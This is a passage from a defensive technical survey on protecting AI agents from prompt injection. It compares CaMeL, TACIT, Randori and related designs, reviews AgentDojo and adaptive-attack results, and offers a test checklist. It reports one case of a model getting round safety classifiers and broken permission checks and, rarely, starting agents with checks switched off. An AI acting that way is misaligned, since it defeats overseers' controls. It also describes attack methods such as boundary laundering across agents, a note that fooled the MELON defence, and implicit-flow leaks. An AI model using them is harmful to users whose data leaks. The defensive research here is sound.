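An agent that delegates work to other agents has a further weakness, even if each agent has its own planner and quarantined model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One sub-agent read the applicant database and another sent messages. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

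Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner received that instruction. But the coordinator's program put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats a request as coming from its user. That planner read the hidden instruction and added a step to email the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

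Their remedy splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The program that runs the planner's code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Anything that does depend on it must be sent as a variable, which the receiving planner can pass on but not read.

To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without isolation, 0.2% when each agent was isolated separately, and none when requests were also split. Without isolation, success rates varied widely by model, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to none against GPT-5.5. Every attack that succeeded despite separate isolation used boundary laundering, so splitting requests closes a real gap, though few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it.

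Across 112 industrial maintenance tasks, isolating each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting requests lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because a planner had committed to a program before any data arrived. In several runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned something similar, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

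### How rigid the pattern has to be

Critics can reasonably object that the pattern fails on the tasks people most want to delegate. According to *Trident*, only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, so good results on that benchmark are weak evidence about such tasks. The paper introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. No attack on CaMeL succeeded there, but with no attack present it completed 7.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

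Those figures probably overstate the drawbacks of separating the two models. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a data policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted text. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed. The policies came from AgentDojo, and other policies might have blocked fewer calls.

The Trident system keeps the separation but lets the planner revise its plan. The planner can ask the quarantined model questions with a limited set of answers, then choose its next call accordingly. A third model writes the rules for tool calls from trusted inputs alone. Each answer uses up the bits it could carry from a budget β, and each signal of success or failure that untrusted data could affect uses one bit of a budget σ. If the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same, an attacker can cause at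 most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible steps. The bound does not count differences in the hidden text that those steps carry.

A proof checker has verified the bound, but it is loose in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow about 16.8 million sequences. The researchers set the budgets too high to run out during the tests, so the measured security came from the rules on tool calls, the user's approvals, and hiding the text.

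Under attack, the system completed between 54.2% and 74.2% of runs on the new benchmark, depending on the model, and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, while up to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed hidden text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. Hiding the text therefore seems to reduce task completion less than preventing the planner from revising its plan.

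The system completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take. It cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an unprotected agent. Its guarantees do not cover confidentiality, so protecting the customer file requires a separate control on what each message may contain.

Even a strong model can benefit from this separation. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test without isolation, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. With the pattern in place, an email cannot add a tool call, even if the attack is new and the quarantined model obeys it completely. Alice can easily get that protection for her summary, because the planner can choose every call before the quarantined model reads any email. If she instead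 asks the agent to deal with the supplier's email, the planner has to learn what the supplier wants, so she should check any payment herself.

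## Attach permissions to values and enforce them in code

A fixed plan stops an email from adding a tool call, but the planned calls may still use values taken from the email. Capability-based architectures deal with this by attaching permissions to individual values, or to the code that handles them. Ordinary software checks the permissions, so protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

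### Two meanings of "capability"

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966 as unforgeable rights to use a computer's resources. In some programming languages, a capability is an ordinary value, such as an open file, and code can use the file only if other code has passed it that value. Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing file from the compiler, because a user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the file chosen to hold debugging output, and an ordinary user would not have had one for the billing file.

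CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") uses "capability" to mean a tag that travels with a value. The tag records the value's sources and permitted readers, much like a label in Fides. A separate policy uses the tag to determine whether a tool may receive the value. Holding a tagged value doesn't give a program the right to do anything with it.

A designer who relies on rights has to check which code holds them, while one who relies on tags has to check that every tag is correct and that the policies use the tags properly.

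### CaMeL on Alice's emails

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It keeps the planner and quarantined model of the dual-LLM pattern, but the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program step by step and calls the tools. Willison explains that DeepMind built its own interpreter to record which variables came from which others and to check a policy at each tool call.

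For Alice's request, the program would fetch the three emails, use the quarantined model to summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. Suppose again that the manager also received the two routine emails, but the attacker's email went only to Alice. The summary's tag then lists the emails among its sources and Alice as the only permitted reader. The manager's address appears in Alice's request, so the address's tag lists Alice as the source.

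Willison's example policy allows an email to go out without approval if the recipient's address is trusted, so the manager receives the summary. The hidden paragraph can still distort the summary, but the program has no step that reads the service key or fetches a web address.

The tags matter more if Alice asks the agent to send the summary to "whoever is handling the order", and the emails name that person. The attacker's email may cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and a plain dual-LLM agent would send the summary there. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from an email, so it blocks the call or prompts Alice to approve it.

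A stricter policy could also require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the text, but like the equivalent rule in Fides, it would block the original summary too.

Each policy in CaMeL is a Python function. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the function receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason. One policy blocks a bank password change unless the new password came from a trusted source. Others depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

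The protection also depends on how much the program allows. In tests of CaMeL without its policies, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool each instruction named. An attacker could then choose any of those tools by putting instructions in the file, without changing the program.

### Two gaps in the tracking

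*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows two ways secrets can get past CaMeL's tags even when the policies are correct.

A secret can leak through a branch that the program doesn't take. CaMeL raises a variable's tag when the program changes the variable based on a secret. But suppose the program changes a public variable only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps both its value and its public tag. The unchanged value then reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can use it to decide whether to send an email. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described in 1976.

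The other gap is in the software around the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write a corrected version and tries again. An ordinary Python loop controls these attempts, and CaMeL doesn't track the information that reaches it. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal up to one bit. Repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret, and a 128-bit key would take about 128.

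Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into other text could make the result count as trusted. In Alice's agent, a program that put "Summary:" before the quarantined model's answer might therefore remove the answer's untrusted tag.

These findings don't mean the attacker's email can easily steal Alice's key, because the planner first writes its program from her request alone. The email therefore cannot make the planner write a program that exploits a gap. The risk is greater if the planner is untrustworthy or happens to write such a program. Error messages are another possible route, because they can contain information from the data and the planner uses them to correct its program. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee.

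### A language with a machine-checked guarantee

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to close gaps like these. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. The interpreter also labels the program's current position to record which data influenced the decision to go there.

A program in this language cannot overwrite variables and can change only the conversation. The interpreter stops the program if a decision based on a secret would change a public conversation. If the interpreter relabelled the conversation as secret instead, the label would reveal which way the decision went, because the conversation would stay public in a run that skipped the change.

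The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that may fail to finish. Take two inputs that differ only in what an observer is not allowed to see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results the observer can see for each input, and let div be the probability that the program produces no result. Then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

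If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero, and the observer's results are equally likely with either secret. If it fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the probabilities of the observer's results differ by at most 3 percentage points on this measure. Within the model, the guarantee therefore allows a program to leak information only through whether it finishes. It covers every program in the language, including code that an AI model writes during a run.

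Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem and confirmed that the interpreter follows the rules the theorem describes. CaMeL has no comparable proof. The theorem still assumes that the developer labelled the data sources correctly and put a check at every sink. It also simplifies by treating all tools and data sources as part of the program.

The researchers tested the language by using it to write an agent called Randori. The agent first practises on artificial data, where it can correct its program as often as necessary without learning anything secret, and then runs the finished program on the real data. Practice doesn't reveal violations of the information-flow rules, which appear only in the real run.

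Randori can also endorse untrusted data, for example when a user asks it to pay a bill described in a file. The planner writes each endorsement into the program before the agent reads anything. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, though it can let an attacker's text influence an action.

### What Randori's tests measured

Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, running each task three times. The table gives the share completed with no attack present.

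| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, policies always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so the differences between the top two rows mean little. The drop with CaMeL's policies on is larger, but the comparison with Randori is uneven because Randori enforces only a subset of those policies and can endorse data that CaMeL would block. When the researchers removed endorsement, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. The looser policy probably accounts for much of Randori's advantage, since proving that labels work correctly does not itself make an agent more useful.

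Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Both were against GPT-5.2 on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the bill with a false one, and the agent had endorsed the file's contents. Removing endorsement blocked this attack, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill.

The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, but most of those runs were weak tests of the defence's labels. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required an action that would never appear in a sensible program for the task, so planning in advance was normally enough to stop them. The other 47 combinations tested the labels better, and the attacker succeeded in two of those 423 runs.

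CaMeL's policies improved security on this benchmark only slightly. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, including two that used the loop described above, and none succeeded in 588 with them on. The policies could matter more against an attacker who studies the plan and corrupts the values it uses, but this test used a fixed set of attacks.

### Letting a compiler reject leaks

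CaMeL checks values while a program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks the whole program before any of it runs. TACIT requires the agent to write its actions in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities, in the original sense of rights, each piece of code holds. The compiler rejects code that uses an undeclared capability.

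TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper called Classified. A program can apply a function to the wrapped data only if the function has no side effects, meaning it cannot write a file, contact a server or print anything. The result is also wrapped, so the agent can, for example, count the entries in a customer file but cannot read the count.

Suppose Alice's service key and customer file are classified, and her agent obeys the hidden paragraph. The agent writes a program that opens the key and sends it to the attacker's server, but the compiler rejects the program because the function that opens the key also uses the network. If the agent tries to print the key, the text "Classified(\*\*\*\*)" enters its context, while Alice sees the real value on her own screen.

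An agent that cannot read classified text can still have it summarised. The program passes the text to a separate, trusted model, which might run on Alice's computer, and receives a summary that is also classified. For the program to email that summary to the manager, the designer would have to provide a tool that accepts classified text and sends it only to an approved address.

TACIT doesn't need a planner isolated from untrusted text. Its agent can read an ordinary email and choose its next step based on the contents. A program written in advance can do this only for situations the planner expected. But an injection can influence anything TACIT's agent is permitted to do. If the three emails are not classified and the agent may write to anyone, an injection could make it forward the routine emails to the attacker.

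Permissions can also expire. The agent can access a folder only within one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to save that access for later. If the agent runs several programs in a session, each must request access again. Classified data stays wrapped for the whole session.

### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran everything with the secrets classified and again with them as plain text.

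| Model and protection | Leaks in 120 runs with injections | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, classified | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain text | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection even without protection, so those 120 runs don't show that the wrapper made it safer. The clearest evidence comes from MiniMax M2.5, which revealed secrets in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests when the secrets were plain text and to none when they were classified. Claude's lower completion rate without protection may be an artefact, since Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

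Odersky and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard tasks with two models. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful under the benchmark's rules. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the policy allowed.

They describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's, but this is generous for o4-mini, which completed fewer tasks with TACIT than with CaMeL in all four domains, including 52.9% against 81.4% on office tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were closer except on travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%. The CaMeL figures come from its original paper, so the test conditions may have differed.

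Having to write Scala did not seem to hinder the models much. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 7.9% of the programs needed correction before they would compile. One model solved 41.7% of a set of real programming problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

The guarantee covers only code written in the language, so if the agent may run an outside command, the compiler cannot check what that command does. TACIT also doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and someone has to verify the library that gives agents access to files and networks. The reusable part of that library is about 1,000 lines of code.

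Strict policies also lower task success when programs are checked in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar method, in which a type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them, close to CaMeL's 7. The two systems enforce similar policies by different means, so the policies probably cause most of the loss.

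### Rules about a whole plan

A policy that CaMeL checks at one tool call cannot easily require something to happen later. A company might want every security ticket that an agent opens to be resolved or passed to a specialist. Nikolaou and colleagues add such rules in CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the planner's program before any tool runs. In temporal logic, which describes the order of events, the ticket rule is

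$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\mathrm{open}\Rightarrow\mathbf{AF}(\mathrm{resolve}\lor\mathrm{escalate})\big).$$

It requires that opening a ticket eventually leads to one of the two outcomes on every possible path through the program. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path and prompts it for a new program. Alice's designer could similarly require every program to ask for her approval before sending an email.

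CaMeLoT could express the security part of 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The two systems agreed on whether to allow or block a program in 59 of 75 cases where the program suited the task. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL used facts available only at run time, such as a document's current readers. CaMeLoT therefore supplements CaMeL's run-time checks. It also treats any uncertain source as untrusted, so it can block safe programs.

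### Who writes the policies

In CaMeL, developers or users must write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". The interpreter enforces each policy exactly as written, so one that is too strict blocks legitimate work or causes approval fatigue, and one that is too loose allows a leak.

Policies can also be unsafe together even if each is reasonable alone. *SoK* (2026) lists combinations of permitted flows among CaMeL's remaining risks. For example, one policy might let Alice's agent copy a customer record to a shared folder, while another lets it invite the supplier to that folder.

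Some systems have the agent's own model write the rules for each request. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 openly available models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. In Progent, where the model writes a policy and updates it after each tool call, attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models. The policies were often too strict as well as too loose, since they also blocked between 25% and 77% of the agents' attempts to change or send something during attacks.

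The program that CaMeL's planner writes also affects security, but human developers had written the policies, so a bad program usually failed instead of letting an attack through. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. With one model, however, 68% of runs produced no working program, and the average run used about 94,000 tokens, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. These failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models, which are much better at writing code.

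Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, derives its rules from each tool's technical description instead of having a model write the policy. It allows a change or message only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines what it affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2% but well below the unprotected agent's 50.2%. The rule would work for Alice if her request included the manager's address. It does not restrict what the message says, so keeping customer data out of it would still require a separate control.

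An organisation could also reuse the access rules it already has. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose that an agent may act only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it. If *X* is that group of people and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* may perform action *a*, the permitted actions are

$$\{a : P(u,a)\ \text{for every}\ u\in X\}.$$

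Suppose an outsider's document leads Alice's agent to try to create an event in the company calendar. Alice may create events but the outsider may not, so the system refuses without deciding whether the document contains an attack. It would also refuse if the document were a harmless invitation that Alice wanted to accept.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule prevents people from using an agent to exceed their permissions, provided that the system records everyone who influenced each action. If an employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author, the system no longer takes the attacker's lack of permission into account. The proof does not cover leaks through messages or whether the company's access rules are right. In their AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so the results do not show how well the rule would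 work for an agent that also has to send or change things.

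## Choose a combination and test it against an attacker who adapts

None of these designs covers everything an attacker could want from Alice's agent, so designers normally combine several. The right combination depends on what the task needs. It is hard to test because an attacker can study the defence before writing the email.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Service key | Customer file | Choice of action | Content of the summary | Assumes | Costs |
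|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stops the plain key, but can miss a disguised one | Catches some extracts and paraphrases | Blocks a call only if its text or destination looks wrong | Cannot detect a plausible lie | The leak is visible in one output | False alarms |
| Credential scoping with a broker | Hidden, unless a service's response contains it | Out of reach if the task doesn't need it | Limits what each key can do | No protection | The agent cannot alter the broker | Rules for every service |
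| Information-flow control | Cannot go to anyone who may not read it | The same, but the agent's choice of steps can still reveal facts | Blocks important actions that untrusted text prompted | Marked as untrusted | Every source has the right label | Refused tasks or more approvals |
| Dual LLM | Safe if the quarantined model never receives it | The same | An email cannot add a call, but can change a value or a branch | No protection | No untrusted text reaches the planner | Tasks whose next step depends on the text |
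| Capability-based architecture | Cannot go where the policies forbid | The same, with some gaps in tracking | Code checks values (CaMeL) or permissions (TACIT) | No protection | Correct policies and a sound interpreter or compiler | Policy writing and failed programs |

The column for the summary's content is almost empty. Alice wants the attacker's email summarised along with the others, and ordinary code can't tell a false sentence from a true one. Processing each email in a separate session would keep the lie out of the other emails' summaries, but a model that ignores the hidden paragraph would help more.

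Some of the designs make up for each other's weaknesses. A broker keeps a key out of logs and away from the company hosting the model, which labels do not do. But the broker adds the key to any permitted request, whoever prompted it. A label check can refuse a request that a stranger's email prompted.

### From the task to a combination

The survey by Kim and colleagues describes agents along seven dimensions: how trustworthy their inputs are, how sensitive their data is, who decides the workflow, and what actions, tools, memory and user interface they have. More flexibility in any of these generally gives an attacker more opportunities, so a designer can set each one to the least flexible level at which the task still works. Alice's summary needs emails from anyone and one sending action. It doesn't need memory, a workflow set by the model, or an interface that loads images, a feature the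 EchoLeak attack relied on.

The designer can then work through the following steps, stopping to check after each whether the task still works.

1. Remove all private data and every tool that the task does not need.
2. If the task needs a key, put the key behind a broker that approves specific operations.
3. If the same steps work whatever the untrusted text contains, fix them before the agent reads it, and withdraw all other tools at that point.
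4. If a step uses a value from untrusted text, such as an address, track where the value came from and have code check it, or ask the user to approve it.
5. If private data must go to someone who can't already read it, label the data and write a release rule.
6. If the next step depends on what the text says, give the planner only answers from short lists, and require approval for anything that is hard to undo.
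7. Add an output filter to catch accidents and crude attacks.

Small changes in Alice's request lead to different combinations.

| Alice's request | What the designer adds |
|---|---|
| Summarise three emails for my manager | Fixed steps, no access to the key or customer file, and approval of the final text |
| Include the status of any order they mention | A broker that permits a few status lookups |
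| Send the summary to whoever is handling the order | A tag on the address, and approval if it came from an email |
| Answer the supplier from the customer file | Labels on the record, a rule about what the supplier may learn, and approval of the exact reply |
| Deal with whatever is in my inbox | Short-list answers for the planner and approval of each important action |

Some evidence suggests that removing tools early is worth the effort. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple filter that had the model choose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data, then removed the rest. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. Alice's task has this problem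 because it needs the email tool, so the designer also has to fix the recipient in advance.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the published results for these designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built. The original version has four simulated environments and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

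In each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, code checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the attacker received an email. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection could fool the judge too.

The benchmark produces three figures: the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the task under attack without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker's goal succeeds. Researchers who try several attacks can count a case as broken if any of them works. If *C* is the set of cases, and *s*ₖ(*c*) is 1 when attack *k* succeeds in case *c* and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate is

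$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_k s_k(c).$$

The result depends heavily on the attack's wording. In the 2024 tests, one attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed "the user", but in only 23.2% when it used the wrong name. A low success rate can also reflect a weak agent, because some models seemed secure when they simply could not complete the attacker's task, even when they followed its instructions.

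AgentDojo scores from different papers aren't comparable enough to rank the four designs. The papers use different models, and some report task completion with policies off while others report it with policies on. Garby and colleagues ran only the 16 banking tasks, and Costa and colleagues excluded some nominal successes that their policies permitted. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 cases. A fair comparison would run every design with the same model, tasks, policies and attacks.

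AgentDojo also doesn't measure whether a secret leaks through the agent's choice of words, because its attacker goals are actions, such as sending someone a security code. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email would probably do worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo.

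### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

AgentDojo is meant to be extended with new attacks, but many papers reuse the existing ones. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

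In each round of their automated attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers ran these attacks using gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model altered earlier attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's tool calls while testing their attacks.

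| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds an optimised safety prompt | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% for three detectors, 71% for the fourth |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Every case for one, up to 95% for the other |

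MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under the adaptive search. One of the filters that failed, made by the company Protect AI, was among the detectors that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, when detection reduced attack success to about 8%.

Detection is difficult because an attack can read like ordinary office administration. One attack was presented as a new company policy that required the agent to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter that blocked it would probably also block many genuine messages.

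Another attack defeated MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the results probably contain an injection. The attacker added a note telling any system summarising the file to ignore the malicious instructions, so the suspicious call appeared only in the first run.

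The researchers tested the defences under demanding conditions, with no limit on the attackers' computing power. The search against filters also used each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they matter less to Alice. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking them by these figures. Automated search may understate the risk, since it succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of challenges, while the human participants collectively beat all of them.

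None of the 12 defences used a credential broker, withdrew tools or tracked where data could go, and CaMeL was not among them. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of how well the four designs would resist attack. An attacker facing one of them would gain little from more persuasive wording and would instead look for a mislabelled source or a loose policy. Two such attacks have already worked in tests: a false bill that the user had told the agent to pay, and an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner.

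*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) separates the effect of retrying from the effect of adapting. It used a language model to write new attacks for 215 scenarios involving business software. Allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and letting the attacker use feedback added another 8.3 points. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −4 to +21 points.

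Attacks in that benchmark succeeded in 32% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the model. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for a company that connects agents to business software, call these rates upper bounds because they selected the scenarios using one of the weaker models. Two kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time because the user's request set an explicit limit, such as "update ONLY the description". Alice can get some protection just by making her requests equally precise.

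### The laboratories' case for trained resistance

AI companies put much of their effort into training models to ignore injections and adding classifiers around those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of its current model, describes this approach. Probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the company's coding agent, a classifier then blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed" because one layer checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions.

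Test results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100. Later tests used a benchmark of 37 scenarios from the security firm Gray Swan, based on attacks from its public competitions. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 working as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark.

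Trained resistance also has advantages the four designs lack. It can protect the content of Alice's summary, and it works when she asks the agent to deal with whatever is in her inbox. It avoids mistakes in data labels and policies because it needs neither. The agent can also still complete tasks that a fixed plan could not handle.

Measured resistance varies greatly with the setting, however. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tests used different attacks, so the higher coding rate does not mean the newer model was weaker.

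The two layers also may not fail independently. Nasr and colleagues got their attacks past both the model and the detectors, even when they combined several detectors. They did not test Anthropic's current layers, which may be much stronger. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so a text that gets past both layers once may work against many users.

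Some limits also have to work when there is no attacker. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but they are a good reason to put important checks where the agent can't change them.

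Supporters of deterministic limits want code to block certain actions however convincing the attack is. Such code can have bugs or enforce a bad rule, as when EchoLeak went through a permitted Microsoft service. But a designer can find and fix a faulty rule, while nobody can list every text that might persuade a model. It makes sense for Alice to use both kinds of defense. Code should keep the customer file out of the session, because even a small chance of leaking the whole file is unacceptable. A similar chance of a misleading sentence in her summary may be acceptable, because she checks the text before it goes out.

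### What zero successes prove

Suppose a team attacks Alice's agent 1,320 times and never succeeds. If each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\mathrm{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,320 trials, this gives an upper bound of about 0.23%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a success. The 129 browser scenarios that Opus 5 withstood give a bound of about 2.3% for similar scenarios.

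Repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. If the 1,320 trials were 33 texts run 40 times each, and each text either always worked or always failed, the team would effectively have only 33 trials, and the upper bound would be about 8.7%.

The Opus 4.5 results show that attack attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in 100 attempts about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. An average success rate can therefore hide a few weak points, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

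Most importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like those the team tried. MetaSecAlign's 2% rate would have been just as misleading if researchers had repeated the same fixed attacks a million times, because repetition makes the estimate more precise but can't reveal weaknesses that only other kinds of attack would expose.

### A test list for Alice's agent

1. **Switch on the real policies.** Test the agent with the policies, approval settings and model that Alice will use. Include any fallback model, since Anthropic's products can pass a request to an older model when a classifier blocks the newer one.
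2. **Measure utility in the same runs.** Record how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, and how many approvals it needs. Include tasks whose next step depends on an email. Count a run as fully successful only if the attack fails and the agent completes the task.
3. **Record all network traffic.** Put decoy keys and invented customer records in the test accounts, then check what leaves the system, including domain name lookups and redirected requests. The Silent Egress experiment found that a harmless reply often hid a successful theft.
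4. **Audit the labels.** List every field that each tool returns, who can write to it and which label it gets. Put an injection in every field an outsider can influence, including those labelled as trusted, and check what happens when a label is missing.
5. **Assume that the model obeys.** Replace the model that reads the emails with a script that returns whatever the attacker wants. If the protection comes from code, the key and customer file should still be safe.
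6. **Change the secrets.** Compare what an outsider can observe in runs with different keys and customer files, repeating each run to allow for chance.
7. **Give the design to the attackers.** Let skilled people read the policies, watch the tool calls and revise their attacks. Use code to decide whether they succeeded, because an attack can also fool a judge model.
8. **Test again after each change.** A new model, tool or policy can open a route that was closed before. Keep the successful attacks for these later tests, but have people write new ones as well.

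## Limit the damage after a secret has been read or leaked

An agent can pass all of these tests and still leak something later, so Alice's company needs a plan for responding to a leak. Its options depend on how far the secret has spread. A key that has only reached the agent's context is a small problem, but the company can't take back a customer's record once it is on an attacker's server.

### How far the secret has gone

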